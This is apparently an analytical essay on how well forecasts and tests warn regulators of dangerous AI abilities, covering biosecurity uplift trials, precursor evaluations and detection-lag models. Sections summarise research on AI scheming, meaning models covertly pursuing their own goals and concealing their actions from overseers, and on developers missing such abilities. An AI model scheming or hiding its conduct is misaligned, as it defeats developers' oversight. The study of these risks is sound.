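Forecasters had underestimated test scores before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. All three test general skills, so these don't count as resolved forecasts about dangerous abilities.

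AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, and those forecasts can be checked at the end of December. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted in January how long a software task AI could complete by the end of 2026. By early March her prediction looked clearly too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Cotra had also predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In August she at first thought this prediction had failed too, then found the case more ambiguous.

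The institute also surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Most of the panel's questions have later deadlines, but one is close to resolving. Panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. In May it was already 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

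The best models have probably since passed the forecast. If the week-long tasks that Faisal reported correspond to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Metavert's ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons implies an 80% horizon of between four and ten hours.

### The virology test

The largest error in timing came in a study of biological risk. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate when AI systems would reach certain abilities, and how each ability would change the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

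One of the abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to run the test on teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best of five teams by April 2025, only months after the participants gave their forecasts. AI had probably also gained a second ability, answering long questions about creating biological threats.

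The participants' forecasts of harm are harder to check.

| Assumed situation | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

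On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the influenza ability adds. This is the number a health ministry can use most directly, since it bears on whether a rule is worth having, but nobody can test it by waiting. Even if the assumed situation came about, the probability of a year without a large epidemic would be 98.75% without the safeguards and 99.6% with them, so the official would learn almost nothing from a quiet 2028 about which figure was right.

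The experts also seemed unable to distinguish finely between these situations. Their median risk estimate was slightly lower for giving half of all non-experts the ability to make influenza than for a high score on a written test, although the first sounds far more dangerous. The difference may be noise, since each median comes from a few dozen people. Some experts may also have treated the score as a sign of much wider ability.

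A later survey gives a rough check on the 1.5% estimate. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute surveyed another group later in 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists. The median estimate for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two groups were made up of different people and the later survey used a broader definition, which included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. But it suggests that people may find an ability less alarming once it exists than when they were asked to imagine it. An official who planned to act when the experts' estimate reached 1% would have been wrong to assume that a high score on the virology test would raise it that far.

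### What beginners managed in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial much like the one the health official would need (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI systems as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received training in safety and in using AI, but no scientific instruction.

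The main measure was how many participants completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks approximate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Participants in the AI group could use any of the leading models from three companies, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. At the start, these included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days.

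Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seventy-seven forecasters had predicted the results before learning them, and Parry and colleagues report the median predictions.

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
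| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity specialists | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by biosecurity specialists and then virologists. This ranking is only weak evidence that officials should prefer superforecasters, because the groups were small, the differences between them were not statistically significant, and all the questions concerned one trial. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were equally accurate.

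The virologists also misjudged beginners more than they misjudged AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The virologists were therefore closer to the truth about uplift, which the official's threshold measures.

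AI may still have helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

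How reassuring this is depends on the regulator's threshold. The official's threshold was a fivefold improvement, and the trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not provide one. Righetti's threshold was AI enabling an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza. The trial cannot quite rule out an effect of that size, even though its three core tasks were easier than making influenza. The top of its 95% interval for the three tasks together was a ratio of 2.62, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 17%, an increase of nearly 11 percentage points. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

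### Why the help was small, and whether it will stay small

Many people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up by doing and can't easily get from text. The trial offers some support for this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and users' belief that AI was helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks.

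A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), puts more of the blame on the models. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at one step of the DNA task, choosing the right components from a list, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong components and then used the wrong ones.

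By the new count, 60 people ordered materials, but 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded at the manual work, 12 (41%) did. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This is probably an overestimate, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful with the manual work. Still, bad advice seems to have caused much of the failure, and better models can fix that. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

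This casts doubt on the forecasters' next set of predictions. After learning the results, they gave a median forecast that 7% of people with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They may have overcorrected for expecting too much of the 2025 models, since they now expect five years of progress to add only about six points to the success rate. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, so nobody yet knows whether the new forecasts are too low.

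### From a score to a harm

An AI model's high score on a biology test could lead to an epidemic only if a series of other things also went right for the attacker. The evidence on each of these is uneven.

Specialists write the questions in most biology benchmarks and use the proper technical terms. Beginners may not know what to ask a model or notice when its answer is wrong. AI can still help them do much better on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy across a range of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test of long written answers on virology, where beginners with and without AI scored about the same.

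The next step is the manual work, where the Active Site trial found little benefit. An attacker would also have to join the steps and obtain equipment and materials without raising suspicion. The trial tested neither, because Active Site supplied a working laboratory and split the procedure into separate tasks. Finally, an attack requires someone who wants to start an epidemic, and improving a model does little to change how many such people there are. That person must also avoid being caught, and the virus must spread.

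Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In an invented example, a beginner with AI has an 80% chance of getting good instructions, a 10% chance of carrying them out and a 20% chance of obtaining the materials, which gives a 1.6% chance of producing the virus. Perfect instructions would raise that only to 2%, whereas doubling the chance of carrying them out would raise it to 3.2%. A test score can therefore rise from good to excellent with little effect on the danger, but the danger can grow quickly once AI improves the weakest step.

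Some researchers think the need for hands-on laboratory skill is less of a barrier than it seems. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, and their colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that beginners are the wrong people to study because AI will make trained biologists dangerous first. Trained biologists can already do the manual work, so better advice might help them more. The trial did not test this because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

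The trial may also understate the danger from beginners. One of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that such trials measure the model and its users together. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

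In cybersecurity, fewer steps separate a benchmark score from real harm. An attacker needs no laboratory or materials and can use a model on a real target much as on a test, although real targets may be better defended. The survey's largest benchmark error was on Cybench, which is worrying because an underestimate there probably understates the danger more directly than one on a virology test would.

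### What each kind of error costs

If a forecast predicts a capability too late, an official who relies on it will start preparing safeguards too late. Suppose she had used the virology test as her threshold and accepted the forecast that AI would match the experts in 2030. If a rule took 24 months to prepare, she would have planned to start in 2028. The models reached the threshold in April 2025, so the rule would have been nearly five years late.

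The delay would probably have done little harm at first, because models with high scores did not yet give beginners much practical help. People expected models to reach the score later than they did, but they also overestimated how useful those models would be, so the two errors partly cancelled out. Officials can't count on this happening again, because if models have stopped giving the bad advice that held back the trial's participants, the gap between scores and practical help may already be closing.

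Forecasts that are too high can also cause harm. An official who had acted on the forecast of 27% would have imposed identity checks on biologists to prevent help that the models were not yet providing. Filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones. When the predicted danger fails to appear, ministers may pay less attention to the next warning. Some of the early effort is still useful, though. METR argues that developers who deploy safeguards early can use testing and customers' complaints to reduce the number of harmless questions they refuse.

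A standard rule from inventory planning shows how to balance the two errors. Let E be the cost of each month that a safeguard is in place before anyone needs it, and L the cost of each month that it is missing after the ability arrives. The expected cost is lowest if the official aims to be ready on the date by which the chance of arrival is

E / (E + L).

If being a month too late is as bad as being a month too early, the regulator should aim for the median date. If it is nine times as bad, she should aim for the date by which the capability has a 10% chance of arriving. In the first section's example, the chance of arrival was 20% in the first year, so that date is about six months away. Her rule takes two years, so she should start immediately and look for a temporary measure.

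The rule makes the early end of a forecast more important than its middle, and few forecasters publish enough detail for anyone to judge whether their early dates are reliable. The rule also depends on somebody noticing when the ability arrives. A benchmark can give a result within days, but Active Site's trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and companies released four leading models while it was running. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

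The METR article proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on each new model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, so money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run a trial well. Companies would keep releasing models between trials and would tighten the safeguards if a trial showed more uplift than expected. This works only for models that a company runs on its own computers, because it can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

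## Do weaker forms of a dangerous ability appear before stronger ones?

Frequent testing gives a regulator early warning only if a detectable, weaker form of the dangerous ability appears first. If every model that can coach a novice through growing a virus follows one that almost can, a regulator who keeps testing will get some notice even when forecasts get the date wrong. Even people who expect sudden change accept that weaker systems come before powerful ones, but they doubt that the weaker systems will look alarming or appear early enough to give useful warning.

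### The dispute over gradual progress

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that progress towards very powerful AI would be gradual, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will usually build it first. If a developer can raise a large sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would probably have paid for a system that could transform the world, and the profits would have justified the spending.

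Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Christiano's essay line by line in 2021, and the two then debated directly. They agree that forerunners exist, but Yudkowsky objects that a forerunner can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of the effect. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which he estimates has at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but has not got 10% of the way to the Moon. Similarly, an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was very close to doing so but had little practical use. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to earlier methods yet broke the trend in computer Go.

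Christiano had already addressed the comparison with chimpanzees in his essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting for general usefulness, so usefulness could jump when humans appeared. Engineers do aim at usefulness, and whatever they aim at tends to improve steadily, whereas "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time." Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He thinks human evolution shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once, and that nothing guarantees that AI developers won't come across such a change.

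Christiano's reply gives regulators little reason to expect steady growth in dangerous abilities that arise as by-products of other progress. Developers work hard on programming, so the closely related ability to find software flaws should improve fairly steadily. But no reputable developer is trying to make a model better at coaching bioterrorists, so that ability would grow as a by-product of progress in biology and general reasoning.

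Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. On three of its four measures, progress sped up around the time that models trained to reason at length arrived, but on the fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, progress stayed linear. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may have neglected the skill WeirdML tests, writing working code in five attempts without outside tools, yet progress on this skill was steadier than on the other measures.

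Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up programming a great deal well before any catastrophe. Programming tools have improved in roughly that way since 2021, and METR's time horizons have grown fairly regularly, which supports his view. Yet results on AISI's hardest simulated network jumped from complete failure to complete success, so some tests show jumps even in the field that best suits his argument.

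His view still leaves limited time. He estimated that once AI matches human output in some field, it will take about a year to become twice as impactful. Yudkowsky thought an AI system that was mediocre at improving itself might appear a month, or possibly an hour, before an excellent one. Both were discussing AI in general, but if anything similar holds for a single ability, the official's two-year rule would come too late on either view unless she started work on it well before models reached human level.

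### When steady progress looks like a jump

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called skills that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked *emergent abilities*. Scores on some tests stayed near zero through several sizes of model and then rose sharply, so it seemed impossible to forecast them by extending a trend. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring method caused much of this sharpness. Many of the tests gave credit only for completely correct answers, and progress looked smoother when the researchers gave partial credit.

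A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance, p, of succeeding at each. It then completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When the model's success rate per step rises from 50% to 70%, a large improvement, its score on the whole task stays close to zero. The rise from 80% to 95% then takes that score from 11% to 60%. An observer who saw only the whole-task scores in the right-hand column would report a sudden new ability.

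The jump is real for the official, since a novice needs the whole procedure to work, but the calculation also gives her a better way to test. If a model succeeds 60% of the time at each of ten steps and testers let it attempt the whole task 20 times, they have only an 11% chance of seeing at least one success. They would need about 380 attempts to have a 90% chance. If they instead scored each step separately, and corrected the model after each failure so that it could continue, the same 20 attempts would give them 200 results and a good estimate of the 60%.

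An average over the steps can also hide a single weak step. A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each of nine steps and 5% of the time at the tenth has an average of 86%, but it completes the task only 3% of the time. If developers raise the tenth step to 95%, the average rises by only nine points, but the completion rate rises to 60%. Testers therefore need a separate score for every step, so they must already know what the steps are. The calculation also assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. A model that can notice and repair its own errors may do much better than the table implies.

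The effect is stronger on longer tasks. On a 30-step task, raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99.5% would raise its chance of completing the whole task from 4% to 86%. Something like this may have happened in AISI's simulated network, where each model had only a few runs, so an earlier model could easily fail all of its runs and a later one succeed in all of them.

Jumps in ability are hard to predict even when we know why they appear. Forecasters want a measure that improves smoothly and also shows which abilities a model is close to gaining. The best candidate is *pretraining loss*. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures in November 2026 (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's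 chief science officer agrees that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Knowing a model's general strength is not enough to predict its specific abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying, when OpenAI's figures came out, that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. Loss also leaves out whatever a model learns later through *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward it for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, and it attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4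 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss although nearly three years separated them. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have seen almost no change during the years when models learned to reason at length.

### Tests built to catch precursors

Nobody can infer specific abilities from a general measure, so evaluators try to identify precursors and test for those. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines how well one set of precursor tests predicted results on tests of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals against the wishes of its developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of two skills it thought scheming would require, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. That December, it published tests of scheming itself. It later ran both sets on 22 models, giving each model 100 attempts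 at every test.

The precursor tests had low to medium predictive power, depending on the analysis. The easy versions, which gave models the most hints, were somewhat useful, but the hard versions were neutral or misleading. Apollo also looked for a pair of cutoff scores that could serve as an alarm, so that no model below the first on the precursor tests would be above the second on the scheming tests. Some pairs rarely missed a model, but most of these set the scheming cutoff so high that hardly any model could reach it. Stricter pairs often missed models. Apollo concluded that the tests were clearly not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

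The result is tentative. Apollo describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper and based on a small set of tests. It attributes part of the failure to its test design, since each hard precursor test usually required a single unexpected insight that even a very capable model might miss. This is the weak-step problem again, where one obstacle keeps the whole score at zero. On the other hand, Apollo had the benefit of hindsight. An evaluator in 2024 would have done worse, because they could not have known which of the later tests would be easiest to predict.

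Scheming may also be unusually hard to predict. Apollo's later tests measured partly whether a model was inclined to scheme and partly whether it could. Scores on the precursor tests correlated strongly with general capability (0.82), while scores on the scheming tests correlated much more weakly (0.41, not statistically significant). Yudkowsky had anticipated such a difficulty in 2021, arguing that an AI system able to conceal 95% of what it was doing would expect to be caught and so would try nothing, whereas one able to conceal everything would act. Precursors may work better for the virus procedure, where a human attacker supplies the intention and testers need to measure only how much the AI helps.

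Apollo's main advice is to test the dangerous ability directly where possible. This gives better evidence but less warning, because a direct test is positive only once the model has the ability. Giving the model a lot of help at first and then withdrawing it might restore some of the warning, since results on Apollo's easy tests predicted each other better than results on its hard tests did.

Companies' safety plans depend on precursor tests working better than this. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual plan, in which a developer tests for precursors, finds none, and assumes it can safely keep making its models more capable until the next test. Anthropic's first safety policy and Google DeepMind's framework discussed this safety margin openly, and OpenAI's framework depended on it without stating it. Barnett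 and Thiergart, who work at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, think nobody can justify the assumption.

The plan can fail if the dangerous ability follows its precursor too closely. Suppose testers check every six months and the dangerous ability appears four months after the precursor. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, the dangerous ability has a one-in-three chance of arriving before the next test. Otherwise, testers get two months' notice on average. More frequent tests would fix this, but they would not help if the two abilities arrived together, as they might if a single improvement in training produced both.

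Testers can also miss a precursor that already exists. When researchers first tested GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, it exploited 5% of them. A project called Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can prove that a model has an ability but can never prove that it lacks one.

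In their companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add that a precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability. They accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but say that nobody can rigorously show that this order must hold. They also doubt that forecasters will have time to build a track record, because few generations of models may remain before the dangerous ones.

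This standard suits a company that wants to prove its model safe, but a health ministry can use a weaker one. If a precursor came before the dangerous ability four times out of five, seeing it would give the ministry a strong reason to start drafting a rule. Not seeing it would be much weaker evidence that the ministry could wait, and the company plans depend on that inference.

### How late would testers notice?

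Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of the delay between an AI system crossing a threshold and testers finding out. They place all danger on a single scale. The system's true level is y, the threshold is y*, and r(u) is the rate at which tests detect danger at level u, which depends on how much effort has gone into tests for that level. The chance that testers have still not noticed the crossing is

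exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If the rate is a constant k, this becomes e^(−k(y − y*)). Each increase in danger beyond the threshold is another chance for the tests to detect it, and better tests are more likely to succeed each time.

Bova and colleagues work through examples on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. The strong tests have a rate of 2 and the weak ones a rate of 0.5. In two of the examples, the evaluators run out of resources at level 6 and the rate drops to 0.1.

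| Tests | Chance of never noticing | Average lag when testers do notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | almost zero | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | about 10% | just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | about 40% | 1.27 |

In the last case, the chance that testers never notice the crossing is e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. The lag looks shorter than in the second case only because it excludes crossings that testers never notice. If officials set the threshold beyond the point where good testing stops, the chance that testers miss the crossing exceeds 80%, however good the tests are below that point.

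The lag is measured in units of AI progress, so a lag of 1.5 means the system is already 1.5 levels past the threshold when testers discover it has crossed. Faster progress shortens the lag in months, but the system is just as dangerous when testers find out.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They found that good tests at and above the threshold quickly detect when a system crosses it. But if all the effort goes into those tests, no one knows beforehand how close the system is, so the government may be unprepared when it crosses. Concentrating on levels well above the threshold is worse, since testers then detect almost nothing until the system is far past it.

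The numbers are invented, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real detection rates would be hard. Their model also assumes that tests never raise false alarms, though false alarms would make officials slower to trust a positive result. The model is most useful for showing where a testing programme is weak. Apollo's hard tests, for example, would have a detection rate close to zero however often somebody ran them. Bova and colleagues add that competition pulls resources away from testing, and that a company facing a deadline may dismiss a warning as a false positive, in which case early detection achieves nothing.

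### How smooth progress can still shorten the warning

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Tom Davidson, whose work it discusses, expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. A precursor much weaker than the dangerous ability may therefore appear only shortly before it.

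Pachocki's figures suggest that OpenAI's pretraining progress has recently become much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of unseen text from OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

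Suppose a precursor appears at some level of loss and the dangerous ability appears when the loss is 0.05 lower. The gap between them would last 27 months at the old rate, just long enough for the official's rule, but less than four months at the new rate.

The sevenfold figure probably overstates how much warning time has shrunk. LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the pace may slow once OpenAI has caught up. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its text sample is small.

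Broader measures of capability also show less of a change. Two indices that combine results from many tests, ECI and MCI, have no break to match the one in the loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing longer outputs. The accelerations that people do find in such indices are closer to a doubling. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on an index called AECI, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI itself had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, gives a less dramatic account in which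 OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps because each had begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

A ministry could reasonably plan for the pace of progress to double and treat anything faster as a serious possibility. In the example of six-monthly tests, a doubling would cut the gap between precursor and dangerous ability from four months to two. The chance of missing the precursor would rise from one in three to two in three, and when the tests did catch it, the average notice would fall to one month.

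Officials also get less warning when companies keep their strongest models unreleased. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of their trend line, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap in loss between GPT-6.2 and that model. The public knows this much because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Pachocki writes that the decision took some thought, since the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. If a precursor first appears in a laboratory in January and outsiders can test for it only after a release in July, the official loses six months of warning.

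Keeping models private can also make steady progress look sudden. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that Codex, an OpenAI programming model, had popped into existence at a surprisingly high level. Christiano answered that such models improve continuously as developers make them larger. Yudkowsky was comparing Codex with earlier released products, and said he was leaving out OpenAI's internal prototypes. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a regulator without access to the prototypes can compare only released products, as Yudkowsky did.

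How harmful this secrecy is depends on the type of danger. A model that stays inside a company cannot help outsiders grow a virus. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough enough tests before release could catch even a sudden ability of this kind, and that the company could then add safeguards or withhold the model, provided nobody had stolen it. They consider tests at that stage too late for a model that might act against its developers' wishes, because training it and using it internally could already be dangerous.

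None of these tests will reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for. In the terms of Bova and colleagues' model, such an ability has a detection rate of zero, and more testing for other abilities would not raise it. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model, also trained on genetic data, that identifies a biological threat human experts have missed. They think evaluators working with specialists might eventually list all the ways humans could attack, though not with today's understanding. They see no way to do the same for an AI system acting on its own. The problem could get worse as AI does more AI research, because people who no longer understand how a model was developed will find it harder to guess what it might be able to do.

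Forecasting one named ability at a time can miss abilities that nobody has listed, so general measures should be kept alongside the specific ones. Officials can't learn what to prepare for from a sharp fall in loss or a jump in a capability index, but evaluators can treat either as a sign that their list may be out of date and that they should spend some time exploring the new model without one.

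## Do small harms come before large ones?

A government may ignore a warning that comes only from tests, because ministers and voters often want to see that a danger has hurt somebody. Early warning therefore depends partly on AI doing limited damage before it does severe damage. The evidence supports this order fairly well for cyberattacks but hardly at all for engineered epidemics. For AI systems that escape human control, the order depends on how such systems would behave, and people who have studied this for years disagree.

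### Why harm can jump when ability does not

Steady improvement at each step of a task can cause a sudden rise in the number of people who complete the whole task. The consequences of completing it can add another jump. Suppose each person who catches a manufactured virus infects R others on average. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one person dies out after about 1/(1 − R) cases, which is two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If R is 1.5, the outbreak can keep growing, and in the simplest models it infects more than half the population unless people change their behaviour. Less than doubling R, from 0.9 to 1.5, can therefore raise the number of infections from about ten to millions.

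Defences can have a similar effect. A hospital's network may repel every attack below a certain level of skill, so AI models can get better at hacking for years without harming the hospital. Once a model passes that level, it may, within a single week, break into the hospital and thousands of other organisations that run the same software.

Harm can also grow more slowly than ability, because attackers take time to adopt new tools. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026 by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, argues that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the AI threats people expected remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it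 spreads through everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both describe terrorism as a whole, which mostly involves guns, bombs and propaganda, and their view of it is plausible. But the health official could not tell from a slow build-up of better propaganda whether anyone was close to growing a virus.

### How many small events would come first?

Researchers who study disasters often describe their sizes with a *power law*, a pattern in which small events are common and each step up in size makes them rarer by a constant factor. If the smallest event that counts has size 1, the chance that any given event is at least k times that size is

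k^(−a),

where a is a positive number called the exponent. A lower exponent means that large events are more common. Suppose that the smallest event kills one person and that a large one kills at least 1,000.

| Exponent | Chance that an event is large | Average number of smaller events before the first large one | Chance of a large one among the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1% |
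| a = 0.5 | about 1 in 32 | about 31 | 27% |

In either case a regulator would probably see many small events first. The averages are a little too reassuring, though, because with an exponent of 0.5 there is an even chance that no more than 21 small events precede the first large one. The calculation also ignores how quickly the events occur. Thirty-one incidents spread over ten years would provide plenty of warning for the official's two-year rule, but 31 in a month would provide none.

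The exponent has to be estimated from past events, and a short record can't give a reliable estimate. An estimate a based on n events has a typical error of about a/√n. If five attacks suggest an exponent of 0.7, the true value could easily be between 0.4 and 1, so the chance that the next attack is large could be anywhere from one in 15 to one in 1,000. If the same estimate came from 500 attacks, the range would narrow to between one in 100 and one in 160.

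A long record of small harms can still mislead if large harms have a different cause. A thousand bombings planned with a chatbot would be very weak evidence about the risk of an epidemic, because a bomb kills people near it while an epidemic spreads by itself. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They argue that the main weakness of current risk analysis is that analysts have not thought of many of the catastrophes whose probabilities they need to estimate. They propose writing and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically before estimating anything.

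Insurers also lack a long record of losses from terrorism. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has nonetheless required them for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Such a price is only as good as the scenario behind it. But it would give the official a figure to compare with the cost of her rule before anyone has died, even if there are no small harms to count.

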